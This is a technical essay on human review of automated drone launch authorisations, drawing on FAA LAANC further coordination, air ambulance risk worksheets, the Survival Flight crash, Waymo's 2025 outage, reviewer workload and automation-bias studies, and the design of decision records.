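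The rule is perhaps more useful in reverse, to work out the cost that an existing threshold implies. In the example, the mission requires 75% charge and the power check passes at an estimated 79%. Suppose the estimate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about 95% of them are within 4 points. At a reading of 79%, there is then about a 2.3% chance that the true charge is below 75%. If a review costs 20, passing the mission makes sense only if a false go costs no more than about 880. That is plausible if the shortfall means the drone lands with 18% charge instead of 20%. If it could bring the drone down in a street, the cost would be far higher and the check should pass only at a higher reading.

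### Further coordination in LAANC

LAANC's altitude check has a review band between the ceiling and the maximum, which are 200 ft and 400 ft at the example's location. Flights in this band can go to *further coordination*, where the manager of the air traffic facility decides whether to authorise them.

Only operators flying under Part 107 qualify, which excludes recreational flyers. The facility must also be accepting such requests, and the operator needs an app that offers the service. Since version 9.0 of the rules, suppliers that do not offer the service have had to tell operators that other suppliers do.

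Suppose the operator wants to fly the example route at 250 ft at noon on 20 June. The supplier can submit the request from 22 March, 90 days before the flight, until noon on 17 June, 72 hours before it. If there is no answer by 09:00 on 20 June, the supplier cancels the request. The FAA aims to respond in less than 30 days but warns that an answer may take up to 90. A request submitted at the deadline is open for only 69 hours, so the facility can let it expire and still be well within the 30-day goal. The process may suit a roof inspection planned a month ahead, but it does not work for same-day parcel deliveries.

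The manager sees where, when and how high the drone is to fly, along with a safety justification if the operator chose to write one. According to the FAA's instructions to its facilities, the manager can only approve or deny the request. A manager who would accept 220 ft, or 250 ft after the evening rush, therefore has to deny the request.

The manager cannot ask the operator about it either, because the FAA does not authorise facilities to deal directly with operators over these requests. Suppliers must discourage operators from telephoning, and the FAA warns that a call may lead to a denial. These rules presumably protect busy tower staff from interruptions, but they also mean that a safe request can be denied because one fact is missing.

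Standard denial reasons make up for some of this. The manager may choose one from a list, and the supplier must pass it on:

- resubmit at a lower altitude, from 50 to 350 ft lower in steps of 50
- location
- time of day
- duplicate request
- resubmit through DroneZone, because approval would require mitigations
- no sufficient mitigations available

A good reason code shows the operator what to change. If the manager denies a flight at 250 ft and advises going 50 ft lower, the operator can submit a new request for 200 ft, which LAANC can approve automatically. But "50 ft lower" is also the default selection, so the operator cannot be sure the manager chose it deliberately. After a denial, the supplier must advise the operator not to submit the same request again.

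### Airports that never answered

The best-known figures on how facilities respond come from Aloft, which provides LAANC access and had handled 85.8% of all further coordination requests in September 2022. That year it counted over 200 airports that had never responded to a request, including San Francisco, which had received the most. Austin had approved 78.5% of the requests submitted through Aloft. Most requests nationwide timed out without an answer.

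A year later, Aloft (2023) put the number of non-responsive airports at 131. It also reported that the approval rate had risen to 67% over the previous 60 days, from a historic average of 45%. The two airport counts may not be comparable, because the 2023 article describes the earlier figure as airports with a 0% approval rate, which would include any airport that answered every request with a denial. Aloft also does not say how many of these airports had received only one or two requests.

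Aloft also has an interest in the subject, because it sells drone airspace services and has campaigned for better response rates. But it had most of the data, and requests that an airport didn't answer are easy to count. The figures are best read as a record of how the process worked in 2022 and 2023.

Suppliers used to cancel unanswered requests 24 hours before the flight. Aloft reports that a later version of LAANC cut this to three hours and let air traffic staff give reasons for a denial. These changes probably date from March 2024, when the FAA's revision history lists changes to further coordination.

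Further coordination requests rose by 25.3% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the FAA, while submissions to DroneZone fell by 22.4%. The FAA attributes the fall to LAANC's improved handling of further coordination. It also states that it will not publish data from these authorisation requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 131 airports now respond. For comparison, the FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* lists LAANC as available at 726 airports.

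### Air ambulance flights above a preset risk level

US air ambulance helicopters have a different kind of review, in which the operator's own managers decide. Section 135.617 of the federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements* (2014), requires every operator to have an FAA-approved pre-flight risk analysis. Before the first leg, the pilot fills in and signs a worksheet covering terrain, obstacles, the landing zone, fuel, weather, crew fatigue and personal stress. If the risk exceeds a level the operator has set in advance, the operator's management must approve the flight, and the operator must document that approval.

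Operators with ten or more of these helicopters must also have a control centre, where a trained specialist reviews every flight by checking each entry on the worksheet. The specialist helps the pilot reduce any risks and confirms in writing that, in their professional judgement, the flight can be conducted safely. A manager also reviews the riskiest flights.

This has advantages over further coordination because the specialist and the pilot can talk and change the plan instead of rejecting it, for example by choosing another landing zone or waiting for a shower to pass. However, the regulation lets each operator set the risk level that requires a manager's approval, so a flight that needs approval at one company may not need it at another. The managers also work for the company that is paid to fly, which gives them an interest in approving the flight. An air traffic manager has no such interest,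 although an understaffed tower may have reasons to refuse a request or leave it unanswered.

The worksheet must also include a procedure for checking whether another air ambulance operator has already refused the flight. Otherwise a hospital could call one operator after another until one agreed to fly, and that operator might not know that the others had judged the weather too dangerous. Staff can likewise resubmit a mission to an authorisation gate until a more lenient reviewer is on duty. The gate should therefore show each reviewer any recent refusals of the same or a similar mission, with the reasons.

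### When nobody answers

LAANC treats an unanswered request as cancelled, and a gate should likewise keep the drone on the ground until someone answers, although this is not always the lower-cost option. Without a reviewer, the only options are going and blocking, which cost the same at p = 0.002 under the original costs. A mission with p = 0.001 falls inside the review band, but if nobody answers, letting it go costs 100 and blocking it costs 200.

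There are two good reasons not to launch a mission when the reviewer doesn't answer. The gate may be unable to distinguish a silent reviewer from a broken connection, so a network fault could approve every mission waiting for review. The estimate of p is also often least reliable in the cases that go to a person. An operator that trusts the estimate enough to launch without an answer should narrow the review band so that those missions no longer go to a reviewer.

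Unanswered requests now expire three hours before a mission instead of 24. Aloft welcomed the change because it gives air traffic staff longer to respond. But it also gives operators less notice when a request expires, and three hours may be too late to book a crane or a ground crew instead.

A gate for docked drones works in minutes, so it might give the first reviewer five minutes, then alert a second, and close the request if neither answers within ten. For an urgent mission it could alert both at once. It should record the outcome as *expired* rather than refused, because nobody has judged the mission unsafe. Recording the two separately helps an operator see whether it needs more reviewers because requests are expiring, or better plans because they are being refused. Aloft's two descriptions of the same 200 airports show how easily expiry and refusal get mixed up.

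### Limits that a reviewer may waive

A reviewer may not waive a hard limit, so the designer has to decide which limits are hard, and can use aviation law as a model. The FAA's Administrator may waive a Part 107 rule only if it is on a published list, and only after finding that the flight can be safe under the terms of the waiver. The manager of an air traffic facility has much narrower authority and can, through further coordination, approve a flight above the map's ceiling but not above 400 ft. LAANC does not process waivers, and an operator that needs both a waiver and an airspace authorisation has to apply for them through DroneZone.

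The operator of a gate can draw up a similar list. For the example drone, it might look like this:

| Condition | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| Estimated charge within 4 points of the requirement | The reviewer on duty |
| Flight outside the company's normal hours | The duty manager |
| Height above the map's ceiling, up to 400 ft | Air traffic staff only |
| Route through a temporary flight restriction | Only the authority that controls the restriction |
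| Gusts above the manufacturer's limit | Nobody |
| Estimated charge more than 4 points below the requirement | Nobody |

The company can relax its own opening hours because it set them, but it cannot give itself permission to enter airspace that somebody else controls. The reviewer cannot know how much margin, if any, the manufacturer left in the wind limit. Similarly, the air ambulance rule lets managers release a flight with a high overall risk, but it does not let them waive the minimum cloud height and visibility, which are in a different section.

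Stopping a flight should need much less authority than approving one. Air traffic staff can rescind even an automatic LAANC approval, and a reviewer should likewise be able to refuse a mission that has passed every check, for instance after hearing about a crane that the checks missed.

### The reviewer's decision on the example mission

At 14:00 the example mission is waiting for a reviewer because the battery reads 78%, one point below the level at which the power check passes. Under the assumptions above, there is about a 6.7% chance that the true charge is below the required 75%. If a false go counts as a loss of 880, launching has an expected loss of 59, compared with 187 for refusing the mission outright. The drone is on its charger, and a delay of a few minutes would do almost no harm to this routine delivery, so charging it further has a lower expected loss than either.

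The reviewer first checks the 25% wind allowance behind the 75% requirement, because the gate's forecast gives only gusts. The reviewer looks up the mean wind, which is 4 m/s. The allowance covers this, so the reviewer accepts the requirement. In a mean wind of 6 m/s, approving the 78% without this check would have been a serious mistake.

The reviewer then declines the request, orders more charging and asks for a new request at 14:05. If the dock adds one percentage point a minute, the battery reads 83% by then. The restriction list is five minutes old and the wind measurement 13 minutes old, both within their limits. Every check returns go, and the gate approves the mission without another review. The approval lasts until 14:10, when the new battery reading becomes too old.

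The operator could automate most of this. For routine missions, the gate could keep a drone on its charger whenever the charge reading falls inside the review band, and send the case to a person only if the charge stops rising. If the gate also calculated the wind allowance from the forecast, the check would no longer depend on a reviewer questioning the 25%.

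## How well human review works under load and pressure

The reviewer in the example looked at the mission as soon as it arrived. A reviewer who covers a large fleet may have other cases waiting, and may judge each one less carefully as the backlog grows.

### Waiting times for one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour, or one every three minutes on average. The standard formula for a queue with a single server gives the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision:

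mean time in hours = 1 / (20 − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Cases that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 4.3 minutes | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 26% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 20 or more | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, in the end |

The reviewer works no more slowly at 18 cases an hour than at 12. Each review still takes three minutes, and the mission spends the other 27 waiting. At 12 cases an hour the reviewer is idle 40% of the time, yet about a quarter of the cases take longer than the ten minutes after which a gate for docked drones might close a request. (Fewer would actually expire, because each closed request shortens the queue for the rest.)

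The formula assumes cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes the reviewer takes cases in order and never has a break. The assumption about review times matters least. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean time at 18 cases an hour would fall to 16.5 minutes, still far longer than the review.

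The assumption that cases arrive independently matters much more, and it fails in a storm. Suppose a fleet of 60 docked drones has missions due, and rising wind pushes the gusts into the review band for all 60 within a few minutes. If no other cases arrive that day, the average is 2.5 cases an hour, for which the formula gives a mean time of 3.4 minutes. In fact, the last mission waits three hours, and the mean is about an hour and a half. By then the readings are out of date, and the gate may send some of the same missions back to the reviewer when it reruns its checks.

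### Waymo's San Francisco outage

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a surge of this kind for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The requests came from cars already on the road, so the case is evidence about queues for human answers, not about gates that authorise missions before they start.

A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests that led to a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

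During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials cited in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, instead describes over 1,500 stalled cars. The number of stoppages seems more plausible, since one car can stall several times and Waymo's whole fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, was then only a little over 2,500 cars. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026). Waymo eventually suspended its robotaxi service.

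Outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the staff were because they don't know how often requests for help arrived. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless vehicle companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

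Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its main fix was to reduce the number of requests. In a regional outage it can now inform the whole fleet at once, so a car at a dark signal doesn't need to contact anyone. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a kind of triage, but it could not say how many staff it had added.

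Critics thought this too narrow. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Both critics also want large fleets to need further permits. Koopman also told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

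The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the way a company sorts and assigns requests can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so answering requests strictly in the order they arrived may have left one waiting car stuck behind another. Smith was speculating, and wrote most of this before Waymo published its account.

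The critics have a good point about other shared causes, because a message about dark traffic lights would not help in a flood. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets on 18 November and the company paused its service again. Neither incident was a citywide power cut, so they don't show whether the new outage message works.

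A review backlog is less dangerous when missions are waiting for authorisation than when vehicles are already on the road, because a drone in its dock does not block ambulances. The waiting missions start late or not at all. The greater danger may be that a reviewer with 60 cases waiting starts approving them without checking them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

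In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that much of the bias arose because participants had no reason to check properly. This is encouraging for an operator with trained reviewers, although they too can lose the incentive to check if managers count only launches.

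Counting how often reviewers agree with wrong verdicts can overstate the bias, because some may have reached the same conclusion alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person abandoned a right answer after seeing the system's wrong one. An operator could use this measure in training by having reviewers write down a decision before they see the gate's verdicts. The paper also describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

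When a gate sends a mission to human review, it does so without recommending a decision, so the reviewer has little to defer to on the open question. The bias towards deferring to the system is more likely to affect how the reviewer treats the checks that passed. In the example, a reviewer who trusts everything on the screen except the battery reading won't question the 25% wind allowance.

### Errors that pass the automatic checks

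An experiment with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, resembles this situation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote the code, automatic checks ran on it, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the checks fail, and in two it contained an error the checks missed. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

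Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors with a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Beginners caught 17% of these errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The skill gap is a concern if drone reviewers need no pilot certificate, as Part 108 proposes for flight coordinators. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error, against 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the error, so the figures do not prove that longer reviews would have caught more errors.

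### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means people check less after a long run of cases that were fine. In interviews before the coding experiment, one participant described becoming "mindless" after seeing the system do a good job.

The experiment offers some support for this. When a task with an undetected error came directly after one where the checks had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 errors. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. One correct task seems to have been enough to undo the effect of the warning. But the 1 in 11 comes from only six people, and the overall share of errors caught was about the same before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%. The result is a reason to test reviewers in this way, but the figure is too uncertain to base a design on.

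The session was also much shorter than a shift. Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained an error, whereas a drone reviewer might approve hundreds of missions between two dangerous ones. If attention fades with every uneventful case, drone reviewers' catch rate could be well below 39%. However, a gate sends people only the doubtful cases and identifies the check that caused the doubt, while the coding participants had to work this out for themselves.

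### One person and several drones

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, explains that the simplest estimate divides activity time, which is how long a robot can work between requests for attention, by interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with each request. If each drone needs a three-minute review once an hour on average, the fan-out is 20. But with 20 drones, cases arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them. A standard queueing formula allows only about 12 drones if the mean time from request to decision, including waiting, is to be 7.5 minutes.

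Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the limit varies too much with the task and screen design for one number to apply everywhere. They tested 34 people online with simulated groups of 4 to 24 drones. In each seven-second clip, one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

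Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight at once made accuracy lower than if the number had stayed the same. Workload also tended to stay raised after a small decrease, as if participants were still recovering. This suggests that a sudden surge at a review desk could reduce the quality of decisions as well as delay them. However, the finding applies only loosely to launch reviews, because noticing a missing dot and judging a launch are different skills, and Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most monitoring of this kind.

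### The Survival Flight crash

Experiments cannot reproduce a manager who wants the flight to go. On 29 January 2019 an air ambulance helicopter belonging to the company Survival Flight crashed near Zaleski, Ohio, killing the pilot, a nurse and a paramedic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Collision with Terrain* (2020) gives the following sequence:

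- **Before 06:09.** A hospital technician asks the operator MedFlight to collect a patient. Its pilot refuses because of snow and a high probability of icing. The technician then asks HealthNet, which begins a weather check.
- **06:09.** Without waiting for HealthNet's answer, the technician calls Survival Flight.
- **About 06:11.** Survival Flight's control centre wakes the night pilot and asks for a weather check. The pilot accepts the flight 28 seconds later.
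- **06:28.** The day pilot, who has just arrived for the next shift, takes off in a helicopter that the night pilot has already started.
- **06:29.** The control centre asks for the risk level, and the pilot answers that it is green in all categories.
- **About 06:50.** The helicopter hits trees after flying through two bands of snow.

Survival Flight had already accepted the flight when HealthNet's pilot, after spending six minutes on the weather, refused it. Neither Survival Flight pilot knew of any refusal. The technician remembered mentioning it, but she did not do so in the recorded calls, and the control specialist did not ask.

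Neither pilot completed the risk assessment. The night pilot expected the day pilot to fill it in after the flight. Somebody had crossed out the "A" for amber under environmental factors on the flight log and written "G" for green. The company's worksheet also omitted the weather along the route and earlier refusals by other operators, both of which the federal air ambulance rule requires.

The investigators later entered the flight's details into a worksheet with all the required items. The result was "amber critical", two levels above green, which would have required a manager's approval under Survival Flight's rules. On the worksheets of two other operators, the score would have stopped the flight.

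A manager's review might not have stopped the flight. Survival Flight had four managers who could approve one like it, including the chief pilot and the director of operations, and employees said both had challenged pilots who turned flights down. Of 23 current and former employees interviewed, 11 said the company pressed pilots to fly. Management expected take-off within seven minutes of a call, which the company's own director of safety thought unrealistic if the pilot had to check the weather. The company had also offered a massage chair to any base that flew 30 flights in a month, and this flight was the base's 26th that January. In a company like this, a hard limit protects the crew better than a rule that refers the decision to a manager.

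Some of this evidence comes from former employees, who may have had grievances, and the director of operations denied that pilots received incentives. But the night pilot admitted that the assessment was skipped, so that finding does not depend on the former employees' accounts. The NTSB named the company's inadequate safety management as the probable cause and poor FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

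Other air ambulance pilots also work in a hurry. FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* reports that the risk analysis and other safety planning often take place in under ten minutes, and that a single pilot makes most of the decisions. After the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to review every air ambulance operator's risk assessments. FAA's *Conformity Review of Helicopter Air Ambulance Risk Analysis Programs* (2022) ordered FAA inspectors to do so within 120 days. The notice contains instructions but no results, so it can't show how many other worksheets had the same gaps.

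### Staffing for the peak and grouping cases

Adding reviewers greatly reduces ordinary congestion. With two reviewers sharing one queue, the mean time at 18 cases an hour falls from 30 minutes to under four. Careful reviews also need spare capacity. If they took longer by the same proportion as the successful coding tasks did, one reviewer could handle only about 11 cases an hour and would fall behind at 12.

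An operator staffing for a storm would need 18 reviewers to decide 60 simultaneous cases within ten minutes, and most of them would have nothing to do on a calm day. California now requires driverless car companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, which forces them to staff their hotlines for busy periods. But the deadline does not apply to requests from the cars, and Waymo gave no numbers to support its claim of better staffing, so neither the rule nor the claim is evidence that peak staffing works.

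Grouping related cases takes less reviewer time. If 60 missions are waiting because of the same wind forecast, the gate can send one reviewer a single question about the forecast, apply the answer to all of them, and still run each mission's other checks separately. Waymo's outage message works in a similar way. The company has described the change but has not published request rates from before and after it.

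The disadvantage is that one wrong answer then affects the whole fleet. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. That error affected one car, but a single answer to a fleet can release dozens of drones. An operator should therefore have a second person confirm any such answer, and the answer should expire as soon as the forecast changes.

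An operator can also reduce the load before the peak by postponing routine missions when a storm is forecast. Waymo tracked the storm of November 2026 and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Cars still got stuck, but there is no way to tell how many more would have with the full fleet on the road.

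### Written reasons

Requiring a short written reason is meant to prevent approvals like the 28-second one. But a compulsory form is not enough. At Survival Flight, federal rules required a signed worksheet before the flight, but the pilots planned to complete it afterwards. Software can prevent this by keeping the approval button inactive until the reviewer has entered the reason.

The reviewer's written reason should contain a fact that they have to look up. A reviewer can type "Acceptable risk" in two seconds for any case, but it is hard to write "Mean wind 4 m/s, so the 25% allowance is enough" without checking the wind.

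A gate should also make refusing at least as easy as approving. Survival Flight expected pilots who missed the seven-minute target to explain why in a log, so being cautious created extra paperwork. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants let more errors through when correcting them took effort, which suggests that the extra work should not fall on the cautious choice. There is less evidence that writing a reason improves the decision itself. Dissanayake and colleagues mention designs that make people think before accepting an AI system's answer, but did not test one.

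### Sampling past approvals

Supervisors can re-examine a random sample of approvals to find reviewers who have stopped checking, and tell them. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They caught 28% of the undetected errors before this feedback and 51% after it. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

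A sample of approvals has to be large enough to include some of the wrong ones. If 2% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. For example, in the three years before the Survival Flight crash, FAA inspectors carried out 51 surveillance activities on the company and found nothing unfavourable. Afterwards they completed 899 checks, and 26 of them (2.9%) had negative findings. At that rate, 51 checks would all find nothing 22% of the time by chance, assuming that the two kinds of check are comparable, which they may not be.

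Expertise mattered as well as luck. The FAA's principal operations inspector for Survival Flight had two or three hours of helicopter experience and did not know that the worksheet lacked required items. The later checks involved people who knew air ambulances. Whoever samples drone approvals should likewise understand the aircraft and the weather well enough to do more than confirm that every box is filled in.

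Operators can also insert test cases with a known fault, as the coding experiment did, and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures missed hazards directly, whereas a sample of ordinary approvals may not contain any. The gate must not be able to launch a drone on a test case, even if the reviewer approves it.

### Independent second review

The coding participants missed 61% of errors. If two such people checked the same work and their mistakes were independent, 37% of errors would get past both. In practice they would do worse, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Participants caught 75% of the undetected errors in one task but 8% in another, where a pair would still miss the error about 85% of the time.

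At Survival Flight, a second person, the control specialist, looked at the same government weather tool as the night pilot. An icing advisory covered the route, but the specialist had the tool's icing layer switched off and the night pilot did not remember seeing an advisory. A pilot at another company, MedFlight, used the same tool and saw the snow. MedFlight and HealthNet both refused the flight. Their refusals were in effect independent reviews, and they were right, but the pilot who took off did not know about either.

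A useful second reviewer decides before seeing the first reviewer's decision, consults a separate source where there is one, and does not report to the manager responsible for the number of flights. Reviewing every mission twice would turn 12 reviews an hour into 24, more than one person can handle, so most operators would have to reserve second reviews for flights such as the one over the festival.

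## What a decision record contains

A decision record stores the inputs, rule versions, verdicts, result and human actions for one request. Supervisors can sample past approvals, and reviewers can see earlier refusals, only if the gate has kept these records. Operators can use them to find out what to change after a refusal, reconstruct a decision after an incident, and test new rules on old cases.

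These uses need different amounts of detail. A dispatcher with a blocked mission may need one line. An investigator needs all the information the gate had at the time, and a test of new rules needs the same detail for thousands of ordinary requests.

### The record for the example mission

In the example, the reviewer declined the 14:00 request so that the drone could charge further. The record of that request might look like the one below. The names, codes and some of the values are invented.

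```
request:    R-5512, received 14:00:00, routine delivery
vehicle:    drone 07, battery pack 31
plan:       12 km, 10 m/s, 180 ft, digest 8c1f40
rule set:   version 41
LAANC:      XYZ4K7P29QM0, status Authorized at 14:00:00

inputs:
  forecast gusts    9 m/s          local weather model   issued 12:00
  measured gusts    7 m/s          dock weather station  13:52
  charge            78% (+/- 4)    battery monitor       14:00
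  consumption       2.2% a minute  capacity test         2 October
  airspace ceiling  200 ft         FAA facility map      checked 06:00
  restrictions      none on route  FAA list, 61 of 61    14:00

verdicts:
  weather       go      GUSTS_BELOW_REVIEW_BAND
  airspace      go      HEIGHT_WITHIN_CEILING
  restrictions  go      NO_OVERLAP
  power         review  CHARGE_WITHIN_ERROR (needs 75%, passes at 79%)

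result:     human review
valid:      no approval issued

reviewer:   M. Ortiz, duty reviewer
  evidence  charge reading; mean wind 4 m/s, local weather model
  decision  declined at 14:02:30
  reason    "Mean wind 4 m/s, so the 25% allowance is enough.
            Charge and resubmit at 14:05."
```

The record includes the battery pack's number because an old pack holds less energy than a new one. The digest is a short code that a program calculates from the plan file, and any change to the file changes the code. An investigator can use it to check whether the drone flew the plan that the gate examined. Nobody can recreate the plan from the digest, so the operator must keep the file too.

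Each input has a source and a time. For measurements, the time is when the instrument took the reading. The restriction list also has a record count, which shows that the download was complete.

The 14:05 request gets its own record, with a charge of 83%, four go verdicts and a validity window from 14:05 to 14:10. The record should also include the number of the earlier request. If the gate overwrote the first record, nobody could see that the drone launched on a second attempt.

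### Reason codes

A reason code is a fixed label for the rule that produced a verdict. It is most useful when it points to something the operator can change:

| Reason code | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| CHARGE_WITHIN_ERROR | Charge to 79% or more |
| GUSTS_ABOVE_LIMIT | Choose a later time |
| RESTRICTION_LIST_TOO_OLD | Restore the data feed; the route may be fine |
| ROUTE_IN_RESTRICTION | Ask the planner for another route |

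Specific codes show the operator what to fix, although a single code for "weather" or "data problem" would be easier to maintain. LAANC's standard denial reasons do the same for requests that go to air traffic staff. Fixed codes are also easy to count. If half of a month's blocks have the code RESTRICTION_LIST_TOO_OLD, the operator needs a better connection, and loosening the safety limits would not help.

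Passing checks need reason codes as well, because after a false go an investigator wants to know which rule let the mission through. General-purpose rule engines can already store this. One example is Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies written rules to requests. According to its manual page *Decision Logs*, each log entry can include a decision number, the rule version, the input, the result, the time and the labels of the rules that evaluated successfully. A rule that failed would presumably be missing from that list, so a gate should also store an explicit verdict for every check, with "unknown" as one of the possible verdicts.

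### LAANC's reference codes and states

Every LAANC request or approval has a 12-character reference code. The first three characters identify the supplier, the next eight the operation and the last one the authorisation. In XYZ4K7P29QM0, for example, XYZ is the supplier, 4K7P29QM the operation and 0 the authorisation. A flight that crosses from one airport's airspace into another's needs an authorisation from each, so it has two codes, ending in 0 and 1. Air traffic staff might rescind one authorisation and leave the other in force, so a gate has to store and check both codes.

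Suppliers must not reuse a code. The FAA also warns that a code does not prove approval, because the request may still be pending or the operator may have cancelled it. A record therefore needs the request's status and the time when the gate checked it.

LAANC has six states:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | A further coordination request is waiting for a decision | Authorized, Never Authorized |
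| Authorized | The approval is in force | Complete, De-Authorized, Rescinded Awaiting |
| Rescinded Awaiting | Air traffic staff have withdrawn the approval and the operator has not acknowledged this | De-Authorized |
| Complete | The approval reached its end time, or the operator closed it | none |
| De-Authorized | The operator cancelled the approval, or air traffic staff rescinded it | none |
| Never Authorized | The request expired, or somebody denied or cancelled it | none |

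An automatic approval starts as Authorized, without a Pending stage.

The final states leave out a lot of detail. Never Authorized, for example, covers both requests that a manager refused and requests that nobody answered. The operation history fills some of the gaps by recording separate times for approval, denial, cancellation, rescission and acknowledgement. A table in the rules also assigns each kind of event to the operator, the supplier, the LAANC software or air traffic staff.

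An approval that isn't cancelled becomes Complete at its end time, even if the drone never flew. Anyone who wants to know what happened needs the drone's own flight log.

LAANC's record also covers less than a gate's. The supplier sends the FAA the operator's name and telephone number, the time, the altitude, the boundary of the flight and the last edit dates of the map cells. An investigator can tell which version of the map the supplier used, but perhaps not which drone the operator flew, because the registration number is optional. The message has no fields for weather or battery charge. It also omits any part of the flight in uncontrolled airspace, because the FAA is not allowed to collect that information through LAANC.

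Version 9.0 of the rules added a requirement that suppliers keep LAANC records for at least 45 days. If the FAA asks for records, the supplier must acknowledge the request within one business day, and the two then agree on a delivery time. The rule does not specify when the 45 days start. An operator can submit a request 90 days before a flight, so a supplier that counted from submission could delete the record before take-off. The FAA's automated history queries cover operations for up to 30 days after they reach a final state, which suggests that the 45 days should also start when the operation reaches that state.

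### Signed air ambulance worksheets

The air ambulance rules in the eCFR require the pilot to sign the risk worksheet with the date and time of completion, and the control specialist to include a date and time in the written confirmation. The operator must keep the worksheet, or a copy, for at least 90 days from the date of the operation.

The time of completion matters because an investigator can compare it with the take-off time in the flight log and find forms that were filled in late, like those at Survival Flight. But a pilot who fills in a form late can also write an earlier time on it. Software can prevent this by entering the time automatically.

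The worksheet is due before the first leg of an operation, so a flight the pilot refuses may have no worksheet. The proposed US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight may have a similar gap. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that operators would have to keep flight histories, including times, purposes, paths and the people involved. The article's list also covers maintenance and training, but not requests the operator turned down.

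An operator needs at least a full year of records to test new rules. Keeping them for 45 or 90 days is not enough, because records from June to August include hardly any cases of cold batteries. Storage costs little, since 10,000 records at 5 kilobytes each take up 50 megabytes, although complete weather forecasts would need much more space.

### The proposed ANASSA provenance record

*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) proposes a more detailed record for AI agents that work with maps and other location data. At the end of each job, the system would store the objective, the versions of all data, models and tools, every revision of the plan, the failures and retries, and the decisions people made. If two runs gave different answers, an engineer could then trace the difference to the data, a model, a tool or a policy.

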